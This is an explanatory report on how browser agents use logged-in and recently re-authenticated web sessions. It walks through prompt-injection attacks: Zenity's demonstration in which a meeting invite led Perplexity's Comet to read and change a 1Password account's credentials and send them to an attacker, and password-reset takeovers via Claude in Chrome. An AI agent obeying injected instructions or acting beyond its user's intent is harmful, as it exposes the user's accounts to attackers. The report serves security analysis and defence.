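# Browser agents in logged-in and recently elevated web sessions

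## Logins, re-authentication and the two places an agent can browse

A browser agent is an AI system that reads and operates websites on a person's behalf. A user can ask it in ordinary language to compare flights or update a customer record, and it opens pages, clicks buttons, fills in forms and moves between sites to do so. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity have all released browser agents. Much of the work people want to delegate requires logging in to email, banking, shopping or company systems, and an agent working there can do some of what the user can do with those accounts.

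Many websites ask a logged-in user to prove her identity again before the most dangerous actions, such as changing her email address or adding a new access key. Often the site then doesn't ask again for an hour or two, on the assumption that whoever clicks during that time is the person who passed the check. That assumption no longer holds when an agent is working in the same browser. A useful question about any browser agent is therefore whether a sensitive action still depends on something a person did at that time and for that purpose.

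### How a cookie stands in for a person

A browser sends each request to a website as a separate message. So that the user doesn't have to enter a password every time, the server opens a session after login and sends the browser a session cookie, a token that the browser stores and returns with every later request to that site. According to *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), a technical standard for cookies, servers commonly put only an identifier in the cookie and use it to look up the rest. The server's own records can hold the account name, the permissions and the time of the last password check. The browser keeps a separate cookie store for each browser profile.

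On each later request the server checks that the sender has the token, but the token doesn't show who initiated the request. A thief who copies it can enter the service as the authenticated user without needing any credentials, according to *Steal Web Session Cookie*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. An attacker can also exploit the session without stealing the token, because browsers attach cookies automatically, whatever triggered the request. Barth calls the result "ambient authority". The web address specifies the action, the cookie supplies the permission, and the two can come from different parties, so an attacker who chooses the address can act with the victim's permission.

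Web developers know this problem from cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the usual defences in its chapter *Session Management*. Submitted forms must carry a session identifier that the server verifies, and cookies should have a setting that restricts when browsers send them with requests from other sites. Both measures distinguish requests that begin on the site's own pages from those that begin elsewhere. They do not help here because a browser agent loads the site's own settings page, fills in the form and presses the button there.

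Device-bound session credentials, a newer technique, require the browser to prove that it holds a secret, whereas an ordinary cookie only has to be presented. NIST values the technique as protection against theft because a copied cookie is useless on another machine. Software working inside the original browser can still use the session, since the browser supplies the proof.

The closest older parallel is malware. MITRE's *Browser Session Hijacking* (2018) covers attacks in which an adversary injects software into a browser and inherits the user's cookies and sessions, which may get the adversary past two-factor authentication. The malware may need special privileges on the computer to do this, whereas a browser agent gets similar access because the user chooses to install it. The agent has a different purpose, but its requests look the same to the website as the malware's do.

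### Re-authentication and the elevation window

If a site checked only the cookie, someone with a few minutes at an unlocked laptop could take over an account permanently. Re-authentication guards against this by requiring a logged-in user to prove her identity again before a sensitive action. In *Enable sudo mode by default*, a proposal for the project-management software Redmine, Maeda says the aim is to limit the harm from hijacked or unattended sessions. NIST similarly explains the periodic re-authentication of whole sessions as a check that the user has not walked away without logging out.

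Sites have good reasons not to ask for credentials before every sensitive action. NIST warns that people who must keep presenting credentials look for workarounds that defeat the purpose of asking. GitHub (2013) gave a similar reason when it introduced its own scheme, saying it wanted password confirmation for dangerous actions without making users type their passwords all the time.

The usual compromise is an elevated session. After a successful re-authentication, the server marks the session and allows sensitive actions without a new prompt for a limited time, called the elevation window. GitHub's *Sudo mode* explains that a user of the code-hosting service who confirms her identity puts her session into "sudo mode". For two hours, she can then add an SSH key (a credential that gives a computer access to her code) or create an access token without another prompt. The length of the window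 varies from site to site. Geocodio, a service that handles address data, sets it at 60 minutes and lets the user end it early from a menu, according to its own *Sudo mode*.

When a user re-authenticates to change her email address, the server ordinarily records that the session is elevated until a certain time, but not why. The elevation is therefore ambient, like the login. Until it expires, anything that can send requests through the session, including an agent, can use it for any action on the site's list of sensitive actions.

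This risk was tolerable when the second actor had to be malware or a stranger who sat down at the keyboard within the two hours. The user's presence was reasonable evidence that they intended the action. With an agent in the browser, the user may be present and properly identified while the agent adds a key in another tab without their intending it.

### Local agents, remote agents and takeover

A local agent operates a browser on the user's own device, often with the user's cookie store. One example is OpenAI's extension for Chrome, which OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends for tasks that need the user's signed-in state, on sites such as Gmail, Salesforce or a company's internal tools. This arrangement is practical because, as Google argues about Chrome in companies, the browser already holds the context of an employee's workday, along with the access and policies the employer has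 set. The agent can start immediately without new logins, but it also starts with whatever elevation the user's sessions have at that moment.

A remote agent operates a browser on the provider's computers, normally with its own cookie store. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, has a cloud browser of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it does not use the open tabs, saved passwords, cookies or existing sign-ins from the user's personal browser. If a task needs an account, the user has to sign in again in the cloud browser, and that login can persist for later tasks.

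Where an agent's browser runs and which cookie store it uses usually go together, but they are separate choices. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the built-in browser runs on the user's device but keeps its own browser state, and users should turn to the Chrome extension when a task needs their existing cookies. Whether an agent can use an elevated session depends on the cookie store. An agent on the user's laptop with a separate store cannot use a re-authentication she completed in her everyday browser, while an agent in a data centre could if somebody copied her cookies to it.

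Takeover is the step in which a remote agent stops and the person operates its browser directly. The now withdrawn ChatGPT agent used takeover for logins. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent paused at a login and prompted the user to take control of the virtual browser. The software captured no screenshots while the user was in control, which helped to keep the password from the model. When the user handed control back, the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped. The cookies stayed in the browser after the login. Even if a provider's model never sees a password, the agent can therefore still use the account, because the session is already open.

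### Prompt injection, and who asks for confirmation

An agent has to read web pages to use them, and anybody can put text on a web page. Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. In *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), OpenAI classes it as a form of social engineering in which a third party puts malicious instructions into the material the model works from. Parker (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls it the primary new threat to all agentic browsers and says it can appear on malicious sites, in third-party content embedded in legitimate sites, and in user-generated text such as reviews.

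In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to check her calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While researching, the agent finds a malicious comment with instructions to get a password reset code from her Gmail account and send it to an attacker's site. The attack requires no software flaw in Gmail or the browser, because the agent only has to read mail and fill in web forms, as it would for the dinner.

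Parker points out that the consequences can be severe when the agent uses a local browser, because the logged-in sites there are exposed. Companies have built several layers of defence that may well stop most attempts, but none claims to stop them all. OpenAI describes prompt injection as a long-term challenge, comparable to the scams that target people, and Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported the company's view that the problem may never be fully solved. It is therefore reasonable to judge a design by what a misled agent can still do, and the same test applies to an agent that goes wrong without an attacker.

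Most products ask the user before taking consequential steps. OpenAI's cloud browser is designed to ask in the chat before it confirms a booking or makes a payment, and the company gives a similar list for its desktop app that includes purchases, deletions and changes to account permissions. This is called agent-side confirmation because the agent's own software prompts the user, and the website neither receives the question nor enforces the answer. It is easy to confuse with re-authentication because both interrupt the user's work with a box.

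If the agent's software does not recognise a click as consequential, the click goes through without a question and the website accepts it like any other. Re-authentication does not depend on the agent's software, because the website holds the action back until it receives the proof. Users can also turn some of the agent's questions off. The Chrome extension normally asks before it uses a new website, but OpenAI lets users switch this off with an "always allow" option, which it labels as an elevated risk, and the websites would have no way to detect this.

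An advantage of agent-side confirmation, however, is that it can name the action, such as this booking at this price. A re-authentication prompt often requires only a password and then allows everything on the list for a limited time. Per-action approval, an idea ChatGPT Wallet uses for payments, is meant to combine specificity with enforcement by naming one action and authorizing nothing else.

### Four questions about any human check

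The answers to four questions determine whether a login, a fingerprint or a click on "approve" keeps a sensitive action under human control.

1. Could software have performed the act? GitHub accepts a password, a passkey, a security key, its mobile app or a code, and in some cases it sends the code by email. A password manager can fill in a password, and an agent with access to the mailbox can read an emailed code. Software has a harder time with user verification, a check by a device, such as a fingerprint, face or PIN, that its owner is present and agrees.
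2. Was the act performed for this action? A person may have proved her identity beyond doubt and have had something quite different in mind.
3. How long does its effect last? The answer can be a single action, two hours, or as long as somebody keeps the session busy.
4. Whose cookie store holds the result? A login or an elevation is available to whatever acts through the browser profile in which the person completed it, and to nothing outside that profile.

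Some websites let people log in through an identity provider, such as an employer's login service, and rely on its confirmation of who they are. NIST notes that the user's session at the website and her session at the provider run independently. When the website asks for re-authentication, the provider session may still be active, and the provider can then issue a new confirmation without explicitly checking the user again, so she may not have to do anything. NIST leaves it to the website to decide whether this meets its requirements. To inform that decision, the provider can send the time and details of the last actual check.

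### The same attack in three settings

In a hypothetical case, a code-hosting service elevates a session for a fixed two hours after re-authentication. A user asks her agent to summarise the comments on one of her projects. One comment contains an injected instruction to add an access key, supposedly for automated tests. The key belongs to an attacker, who could use it to read and change her code. At 10:25 the agent follows the instruction and opens the settings page. The agent's software doesn't flag the step, so no agent-side confirmation appears.

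(a) The agent is local and shares her cookie store. At 10:00 she re-authenticated to change her email address, which elevated the session until 12:00. At 10:25 the server receives a request with a valid cookie from that session, which has 95 minutes of elevation left, so it adds the key without a prompt. A stronger check at 10:00, such as a fingerprint that the agent could not have supplied, would have made no difference, because it would also have elevated the session.

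(b) The agent is remote and logged in to the service, but nobody has re-authenticated in its browser. When she re-authenticated at 10:00, she elevated only the session in her own browser, because the service treats the remote browser as a separate session. At 10:25 the site asks for re-authentication. The agent cannot provide it, so it stops and offers to let her take over. She can now refuse, and she will if she wonders why a summary of comments requires her password.

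That is a real gain, but only if the agent cannot pass the check itself and she notices what she is approving. The agent could pass the check if it relied on a code sent to a mailbox that is also open in the remote browser. She is used to the agent asking for help with logins, and a general prompt to confirm access may not mention a key. If she complies out of habit, the key is added and the remote session stays elevated until 12:25.

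(c) The agent is remote, and she re-authenticated in its browser at 10:10, during a takeover, because an earlier step in her instructions required it. The session is now elevated until 12:10. At 10:25 the server finds a valid cookie and 105 minutes of elevation left, so it adds the key without a prompt, as in the local case. The attacker has ten minutes more than in the local case because she re-authenticated ten minutes later.

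The separate cookie store kept her 10:00 re-authentication, and all the other logins in her own browser, out of the agent's reach. It did not tie the 10:10 re-authentication to the step she gave it for. An elevation in the remote browser applies to everything done in the session, just as it would in her own browser, and takeover is how it gets there. The protection in (b) also depends on how the website records elevation. If a service recorded it against the account instead of the session, her 10:00 re-authentication would elevate the remote session too, and the key would be added without a prompt.

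In all of these cases, the window limits only the time in which the agent can add a key. Unless the service does something further, a key added at 10:25 still works after the session has expired, until somebody notices and deletes it.

These times all assume a fixed window, but some services renew it with activity. GitHub, for example, resets its two-hour timer at every sensitive action. Under such a rule, the agent's own misstep at 10:25 would extend the window.

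| Setting | Last re-authentication in that browser | What happens at 10:25 | Fixed window ends | Renewed window ends, after the 10:25 action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Local, shared cookie store | 10:00 | Key added, 95 minutes left | 12:00 | 12:25 |
| (b) Remote, not elevated | None | Site asks, user can refuse | No window unless she agrees | No window unless she agrees |
| (c) Remote, elevated for an earlier step | 10:10 | Key added, 105 minutes left | 12:10 | 12:25 |

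Repeated renewals matter more than the extra minutes from any one of them. In the local case, a second attempt at 12:20 would trigger a prompt under a fixed window, but a renewed window allows it and moves the end to 14:20. An agent that performs one sensitive action every hour or so could keep the session elevated all day based on what its user did at 10:00, even if it was not under attack. GitHub's protected actions include viewing webhooks, the automatic notifications that a project sends to other systems, so an agent with the harmless job of checking them hourly might have this effect.

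A limit on total elevated time would prevent this. For sessions as a whole, NIST distinguishes an inactivity timeout, which any activity resets, from an overall timeout, which only re-authentication resets. GitHub gives no overall limit for sudo mode. If a service applied both timeouts to elevation and set the overall limit at two hours, the local session would lose its elevation at 12:00 even if the agent were still active, and the user would have to re-authenticate for the next key.

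## Perplexity Comet and an unlocked password vault

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI search company Perplexity. According to the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, Perplexity released it in July 2025 and advertises uses ranging from organizing an inbox to tracking personal finances. The agent runs locally and shares the user's cookie store.

In September 2025, the password manager 1Password made its browser extension available in Comet. 1Password keeps people's logins in an encrypted vault and fills them in on websites, so they only have to remember the account password that opens the vault. Some customers disliked the idea of having a vault and an agent in the same browser. In *1Password now available in Comet, the AI-powered browser by Perplexity*, community manager 1P_Blake (2025) assured them that Comet would get no access to anything stored in 1Password.

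*PerplexedBrowser*, which the security company Zenity made public in March 2026, demonstrated how an attacker could get around that assurance. Perplexity received no copy of the vault, but its agent could open it in the user's own browser, read a password and change the password for the whole account.

### What Comet did

Zenity Labs built two versions of the attack. Both start when a user asks Comet to deal with a meeting invitation that an attacker has sent. The invitation contains a prompt injection, and the user does not have to click on anything else.

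In the milder version, Comet opened the 1Password website, where customers can read and manage their vaults. It found a stored login, revealed the password and sent it to the attacker with the username. In the more serious version, it changed the account password to one the attacker had chosen, then sent the attacker the account's email address and Secret Key. The Secret Key is a code that 1Password's software generates on the user's device and that the company cannot recover. Signing in on a new device requires both the account password and the Secret Key, so a stolen password is normally not enough, but this attacker had both. The user saw only a harmless reply about her meeting.

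Comet worked in the user's own session, using pages and buttons she could have used herself. The researchers did not exploit a software flaw in either product.

### How one unlock could last all day

The extension fills nothing until the user unlocks it with an account password or, on many devices, a fingerprint or face scan. In the configuration Zenity Labs tested, it then stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. A 1Password help page gives the same figure for the "Balanced" preset on Mac and Windows. The alternatives are "Convenient", which locks and unlocks the vault along with the device, and "Strict", which locks it whenever it is not in use. Companies can impose their own settings on employees.

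According to 1Password, the extension always locks when the user quits the browser. It can also lock when the computer goes to sleep, or after a set number of minutes without keyboard, mouse or trackpad activity. The idle timer protects against a stranger at an unattended desk, but it does much less against an agent, because the vault stays unlocked as long as the user keeps typing, even in another program.

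An unlocked extension also gave access to the 1Password website. In an advisory about a separate problem, 1Password explains that automatic sign-in lets users into 1Password.com without their account password as long as the extension is unlocked. This feature was on by default when Zenity tested it. Logging out of the website would therefore have given little protection, because access didn't depend only on the browser's existing cookies. The extension could open a new session on the next visit.

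Suppose a user unlocks the 1Password extension with her fingerprint at 9:00 to log in to a newspaper. At 14:00 she asks Comet to handle a meeting invitation. Although she has not used 1Password since the morning, the unlock still has up to three hours left, and Comet can open her web vault without a prompt. The eight-hour window is four times as long as GitHub's elevation window, and an unlocked vault also exposes the logins to all her other accounts.

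### A password prompt that no person answered

1Password did require re-authentication for the password change. It asked for the current password at the moment of the change instead of relying on the morning's unlock. Re-authentication can hardly be timed more strictly. A code-hosting service with the same rule would have prompted the local agent at 10:25, regardless of what its user had done at 10:00.

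The check failed because Comet had the extension fill in the current password. The website received the correct password and had no way to detect that nobody had typed it. The correct password showed only that the user's password manager was unlocked.

1Password promises never to fill anything without the user's input, even when only one login fits the page, but an agent that operates the browser can supply that input. The company regards the decision to fill as the point at which responsibility passes to the user, and when it launched the extension in Comet, it described filling as an "explicitly user driven action". 1Password accepts in its advisory on the case, *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026), that an AI assistant may be able to trigger autofill while the extension is unlocked.

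Two further safeguards had no effect on the prompt. The extension fills a login only on the sites saved with it, which is good protection against a fake site that asks for a real password. Comet was on 1Password's genuine site, so the check passed. The launch announcement also said that passwords should never enter the language model's context, meaning the text it works from. But an agent does not need to read a password to benefit when the extension fills it in. (In the milder attack Comet did read one, because the web vault displays stored passwords on request.)

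1Password is more cautious with credit cards than with logins. The extension always shows a confirmation before it fills a card, and a web page cannot hide or cover it, while confirmation for logins is optional. 1Password reasons that card details aren't tied to a particular site, so a malicious page has a better chance of tricking someone into filling them. That priority is reasonable for malicious pages, but when an agent is misled on a genuine page, filling a login may be more harmful because it can satisfy a security check.

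Zenity Labs demonstrated this only on 1Password's own prompt, but the problem probably extends to other websites. Hall and Sen say that an assistant may be able to trigger autofill on any site that matches a saved login. GitHub, for example, accepts the account password as re-authentication. A local agent with an unlocked password manager might therefore open an elevation window by itself, even if its user had not re-authenticated all day. To prevent this, the website would have to require something that neither the agent nor the password manager can provide alone, such as a fresh fingerprint, because shorter windows would not solve the problem.

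### The four questions applied to both checks

A person probably did unlock the vault, particularly if she used a fingerprint. But she did it to log in somewhere else, and the vault stayed unlocked for up to eight hours in the browser profile where the agent was working. By contrast, answering the current-password prompt authorized only the password change being made, but software in the same profile could answer it.

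Either check might have been adequate if it had been independent of the other. Autofill connected them, so a fingerprint the user gave at 9:00 to log in to a newspaper could satisfy a prompt for the vault's own password at 14:00. The effects outlast both checks, because a stolen login works until its owner changes it, and a new account password stays in force until she regains control of the account.

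### Disclosure and fixes

Zenity Labs says it reported the attack to both companies on 3 November 2025. On 24 November, 1Password concluded that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product, but said the report had contributed to planned improvements. Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability on 4 December. 1Password published its advisory on 30 January 2026, and Perplexity introduced its measures on 13 February.

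Press accounts give other dates. Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser* says Zenity alerted Perplexity on 22 October 2025, while The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* mentions reports in both October and November. These articles most likely cover two findings. Zenity had also tricked Comet into sending out files from the user's computer, and seems to have reported that attack first.

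The more important disagreement is about whether the fixes were complete. According to Hackread, Zenity confirmed that the attacks no longer worked as of 13 February. Zenity Labs makes a weaker claim, that the two companies' measures could have prevented the vault attack if the user had activated them all. The Decoder helps explain the difference. Perplexity's block on local files was active by default, but users had to manually set up the protections 1Password added and Comet's list of blocked sites.

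| Change | Company | Date | What it restricts | Active by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection of prompt injection, stricter confirmation before sensitive actions | Perplexity | February 2026 | Some attempts to mislead the agent, and some of its actions | Yes |
| List of sites on which the agent may not operate | Perplexity | February 2026 | All agent activity on a listed site | No |
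| Switch to turn off automatic sign-in | 1Password | December 2025 | Entry to the web vault through an unlocked extension | No |
| Ask before filling a login | 1Password | Available by January 2026 | Autofill without a person's agreement | No |
| Suspension of automatic sign-in | 1Password | July 2026 | Entry to the web vault through an unlocked extension | Yes |
| No automatic sign-in while a compatible agent controls the browser | 1Password | August 2026 | The same entry, during agent sessions | Yes |

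Zenity Labs considers the list of blocked sites the strongest of Perplexity's measures because it applies regardless of what the agent has read. If the user had put 1Password on the list, the attack would have failed. The researchers have less faith in stricter confirmation because people who see many prompts start to approve them by reflex, and attackers can respond to better detection with new wording. Perplexity's prompts are also only agent-side confirmations.

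With the ask-before-filling setting on, the extension fills in the current-password prompt only after a person agrees in a pop-up, which Zenity Labs says the agentic browser cannot see. Re-authentication then requires a person to act again, but that person still has to notice that they never asked to change their password.

The researchers say the attack would have been impossible with this setting on and automatic sign-in off. That is true if the agent has to sign in to the web vault first. If the user had already signed in by hand and left the tab open, the agent could presumably still have read her stored logins until the website's own auto-lock timer ran out, but it could not have filled in the current password without her.

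Zenity Labs lists both settings among 1Password's responses to its report, but Hall and Sen describe only the sign-in switch as an addition. The switch appeared a month before their advisory in 1P_SimonH's (2025) monthly roundup, *December 2025 at 1Password*.

### Whether the defaults have changed

When Zenity published its findings in March 2026, automatic sign-in and the long unlock were still 1Password's defaults. In late July, a customer asked in *'Unlock 1Password.com using the extension' function missing* (hegguardo, 2026) where automatic sign-in had gone. A 1Password employee replied that the company had temporarily disabled it and that customers would have to unlock the website manually. Support staff had already told hegguardo that the company was adding safeguards and hoped to restore the feature, but they gave no date.

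One of those safeguards might be a change in an August release. According to *1Password in the browser 8.12.32* (1P_SimonH, 2026), the extension now prevents automatic sign-in during Agentic Mode, a restricted state it enters when a compatible agent takes over the browser. The mode also supports agents other than Anthropic's, according to *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026), which mainly presents a separate way for Anthropic's agent to request logins. Cohen and Culea do not name Comet, so it is unclear whether a Comet user would have this protection if automatic sign-in returned. The eight-hour preset is still in 1Password's help pages.

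For an unrelated reason, 1Password also limited automatic sign-in to the pages that handle it, after a researcher reported that the extension trusted too many of the company's own web addresses. This would not have stopped Comet, which went through the genuine sign-in page.

### What a second factor or single sign-on would have prevented

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. Zenity Labs says this requirement would have kept the attacker out of the account even after Comet had changed the password. Comet would still have changed the password, so the owner might not have known the new one.

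Single sign-on, in which employees log in through their employer's identity provider, would have stopped the agent earlier. According to the researchers, neither a user with single sign-on nor the agent acting for her could have reset her password without an administrator's approval.

Neither measure would have stopped Comet from reading logins in a vault that was already unlocked. Multi-factor authentication protects new logins, but the attack took place in a session that was already open. Zenity Labs notes that people keep recovery codes in 1Password, and many services accept these codes in place of a lost second factor. An attacker who stole both the password and the recovery code for another account might also get past that account's multi-factor authentication.

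### Where the weakness lay

Hall and Sen call the case an "ecosystem-level risk" that arises wherever an agent reads untrusted content and acts with a user's permissions. They say that nothing broke 1Password's encryption, authentication model or vault design, and that the assistant stayed within the limits of an existing session. They add that the extension gives access to only one item at a time and cannot export the entire vault. Zenity (2026) reports in a press announcement that 1Password traced the root cause to how Perplexity's browser carries out tasks.

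Zenity mostly agrees about where the problem lies but thinks it extends beyond Comet. Its co-founder Michael Bargury said in the announcement, "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems". On this view, Perplexity can make the attack harder but cannot remove the risk while the agent reads outsiders' text and works in logged-in accounts. Zenity Labs therefore wants firm limits on where agents can operate and urged both companies to turn on their strongest protections by default.

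Zenity sells software that monitors and restricts AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the view that the risk is inherent. Both attacks in the announcement were Zenity's own demonstrations using Comet, and it reported no attack on a real user. It bases its claim about other browsers on their similar design. 1Password had good reason to dispute the central finding, but Hall and Sen agree that an assistant could sign in through an unlocked extension, view items and change settings.

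1Password is right that the attack began with a misled agent and that its encryption held. Its defence is less convincing on the password change, where the account owner's own software could pass a check meant for her. The limit of one item at a time also loses most of its value once an attacker can sign in as the owner and read everything. 1Password reduced the risk without waiting for Perplexity to solve prompt injection. It suspended automatic sign-in, which closed the route Comet had used into the web vault for every agent, without customers having to change a setting.

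## Login approvals and one-time codes in Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's AI model, Claude, operate the user's own Chrome browser. Like Comet, it is a local agent that shares the user's cookie store, so it can work on any site where she is logged in. Since July 2026, it has also been able to request logins it does not have through 1Password for Claude. The agent sends the request to the password manager, and the user approves it with a fingerprint.

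Requiring login approval improves on what happened in Comet, where an unlocked vault was enough. But the approval applies only to logging in. It does not limit what Claude does on the site afterwards, and Claude does not ask for it on sites where the user is already logged in.

### Permissions in the extension

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In "Manually approve", formerly called "Ask before acting", Claude pauses for the user's approval before each action. In "Automatically approve", Claude keeps working while a safety check reviews every action and blocks those that look unsafe, and the user sometimes gets a question. "Skip all approvals" removes both the questions and the automatic review. "Automatically approve" is the default in the current side panel, where the user gives Claude its tasks, so a user who never changes the mode doesn't approve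 each action.

Manual approval can also cover more than one action. In the older side panel, which some companies still have, the user approves a plan that lists the websites and the general approach, and Claude then works independently within it. The current panel has no plan and asks about each action, but the user can choose "Allow all for this website", which gives Claude standing permission for that site. Claude should still ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization.

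In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorizations, enter potentially sensitive information or delete anything permanently. Anthropic prohibits it from making purchases, creating accounts or completing instructions it finds in emails or web pages, whatever the user has allowed. These rules can change quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic still prohibited permanent deletions, but by November users could permit them.

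In the code-hosting example, adding an access key arguably counts as granting an authorization, so Claude should ask the user at 10:25 if the model or Anthropic's software recognises the step as one. Anthropic says that actions are not checked automatically in "Skip all approvals", so only the model seems to enforce the rule there. The ban on carrying out instructions from web pages has a similar weakness. It is not a separate defence against prompt injection, because an injection succeeds precisely when the model breaks the ban.

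### Sensitive sites

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the extension by default blocks sites such as those with adult content or pirated material, and asks for permission before it opens financial sites. Anthropic acknowledges that it has probably missed some sites in these categories.

Beyond that, Anthropic mostly relies on advice. It strongly discourages people from using the extension to manage financial accounts, legal documents, health information or work accounts with sensitive company data. Users can ignore this advice, and many of the tasks that make a browser agent attractive at work involve such accounts. Anthropic does not list email or code hosting among the sites it blocks or asks about, although a session on either can give access to much else. The extension's rules depend on the type of site and action, not on whether the user recently re-authenticated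 there.

A company administrator can restrict Claude to approved sites or block particular ones, and an employee's permissions cannot override a block. Zenity Labs considered a similar list of blocked sites to be Perplexity's strongest measure.

Anthropic also recommends using a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. The agent then has its own cookie store, so re-authenticating in the user's everyday profile doesn't affect the agent's sessions. However, Claude starts without the logins that many tasks need.

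### How Claude requests a login

1Password for Claude can supply those logins one at a time. It currently works only on a Mac, where the user first connects the Claude and 1Password desktop apps. 1Password checks through the operating system that the app asking to connect is Anthropic's, and the user confirms the pairing with Touch ID or her account password. Each login then follows these steps.

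1. Claude reaches a login page and sends a request that describes what it wants to do, such as sign in to a certain site. It can add a short reason. 1Password treats all of this as an unverified claim and uses it only to find matching items in the vault.
2. The 1Password desktop app shows the user a matching login item. She can approve it, pick a different one, add others or refuse. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, she confirms her choice with biometrics, in practice usually a fingerprint.
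3. The desktop app sends the approved items in encrypted form to the 1Password extension in the browser, which holds them for that one agent session.
4. Claude stops reading the page. The extension fills in the username, the password and, if the site wants one, a one-time code. It then submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it failed, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks again.
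5. Claude resumes work on a page that is now logged in. It knows which item it used but has seen neither the password nor the code.

As with ordinary autofill, the extension fills an item only on the websites saved with it.

Agentic Mode is supposed to keep the rest of the vault out of reach. While Claude controls a tab, the 1Password extension removes its suggestions and other controls from the page so that the agent can't click them. The mode switches on even for people who have never set up 1Password for Claude. In Comet, the agent could get an unlocked extension to fill in the current account password, whereas with Claude a person has to agree in a separate desktop app. Agentic Mode applies only to the extension, so Claude could presumably read a web vault that the user has left open, just as Comet's agent could.

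1Password lists some risks it accepts. Someone who already controls the user's Mac could interfere with the process. 1Password also verifies the Claude app during pairing but then relies on the app to identify its agent sessions accurately. A compromised app could send false requests, but the user would still have to approve each release of a login.

### What one approval covers

An approval covers the login items the user selected, usually one, for one agent session. The extension keeps those items in memory until the agent signals that it has finished, the browser closes or nine hours have passed. The nine-hour limit is an hour longer than the unlock period in the Comet case, but the agent can use only the selected items.

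It is not entirely clear whether one approval allows an item to be filled twice. 1Password says that approved items stay released until the session ends, but also that the next request starts with another prompt. Engadget's *You can now grant Claude access to your 1Password credentials* describes workflows across several sites that run without prompting the user for credentials at each step.

Whether 1Password requires a new approval to fill the same login again would matter for re-authentication. Suppose the user approves her code-hosting login at 10:00, which does not by itself elevate the session, and an injected instruction sends Claude to the access-key page at 10:25. The site asks for her password again. The page matches the saved login item, which the extension still holds. If 1Password fills the password without a new approval, the fingerprint she gave to let Claude read some comments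 has also passed the check for adding a key, and the session is elevated until 12:25. If 1Password asks again, she can refuse. But the prompt shows a login item and the agent's stated reason, and a misled agent could give a harmless-sounding one.

Even a single login gives Claude access to more than the task requires. In 1Password's example, a user asks Claude to sign in to Amazon and check her latest order. The session cookie that lets Claude read the order status also lets it open her account settings. 1Password acknowledges that its guarantees end once the credentials are filled in, and that Anthropic's safeguards govern what the agent does next.

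The login also outlasts the approval. Anthropic says access ends when the task is complete. That is true of access to the password but not necessarily of access to the account, because the session cookie in the user's Chrome profile keeps working until she logs out or the site ends the session. If she starts another task on the site the next morning, she may still be logged in, and Claude would have no reason to ask 1Password for credentials.

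For the same reason, a site where the user is already logged in never triggers an approval request. Many people keep their email open all day, so the fingerprint prompt protects their rarely used accounts better than the mailbox they could use to recover most of their other accounts. Anthropic's advice about using a separate profile would help here, and combining it with the prompt gives much stronger protection than either measure alone. In a profile that starts with no logins, Claude can reach only the accounts the user has opened for it, at least until old sessions build up.

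1Password's advertising encourages more trust than Anthropic's guidance does. Cohen and Culea suggest that Claude could complete a purchase, or examine a small business's revenue and flag unusual activity in its account with the payment company Stripe. Anthropic prohibits purchases with the extension and advises against using it to manage financial accounts.

### Codes and reset links in a mailbox the agent can read

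Many websites email a code or link when someone forgets a password or a login looks unusual, on the assumption that only the account's owner can read the email. A correct code shows only that whoever entered it had access to the mailbox. This was decent evidence of a human as long as a person had to open the email and copy the code.

An agent in a logged-in browser can read an emailed code in one tab and enter it in another, using an email session that the user may have started weeks earlier. Short expiry times protect against someone who finds an old email, but they do little to prevent this because an agent that has just triggered the code can use it within seconds.

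A reset link can do more damage because it replaces the password instead of supplementing it. In the Comet case, the website required the current password, which the agent had to get from the password manager. A reset link works without the old password, so locking the password manager doesn't prevent the reset. Unless the website requires further proof of identity, anyone with access to the mailbox can take over the account.

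Claude might still have to pause under Anthropic's rules, because it needs permission to enter potentially sensitive information such as a code or a new password. But this confirmation happens in the agent, and the website does not enforce it.

Zenity presented the risk at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, in a talk by Michael Bargury and researcher Stav Cohen on attacks against browser agents. Among other things, they showed that attackers could mislead Claude in Chrome and use it to take over accounts through password resets. According to Zenity, the demonstrations also covered Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and other leading products, and some makers quickly released patches while others treated the behaviour as intended.

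Zenity reported the findings on Claude to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that Anthropic classified them as "informative" and that they were still unpatched. Companies commonly use this label for security reports that are useful but do not call for a specific fix.

Anthropic's classification is understandable, because reading email and filling in forms are intended functions of the extension, and a patch cannot simply remove them. The classification is less satisfactory for users, whom Anthropic holds responsible for everything Claude does in their browser. They can protect themselves by keeping the mailbox they use for account recovery out of the agent's profile. Receiving codes on a phone also helps, as long as the same messages don't appear in the browser.

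### One-time codes compared with passkeys

When a user sets up an authenticator app, the website and the app store the same secret. Each later computes a short code from that secret and the current time, so the website doesn't need to send the code by email or any other channel. If the app is on a phone, somebody normally has to read the code there and type it in to log in.

A password manager can store the secret too, and software then computes the code and fills it in. Cohen and Culea present this as a convenience. In their example, the owner of the small business gets her revenue summary "without going through MFA" (multi-factor authentication). The code still keeps out a remote attacker who has stolen only the password, because the website requires both. But the password and the code now come from the same vault after the same approval, so the user no longer has to do anything separate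 to supply the code.

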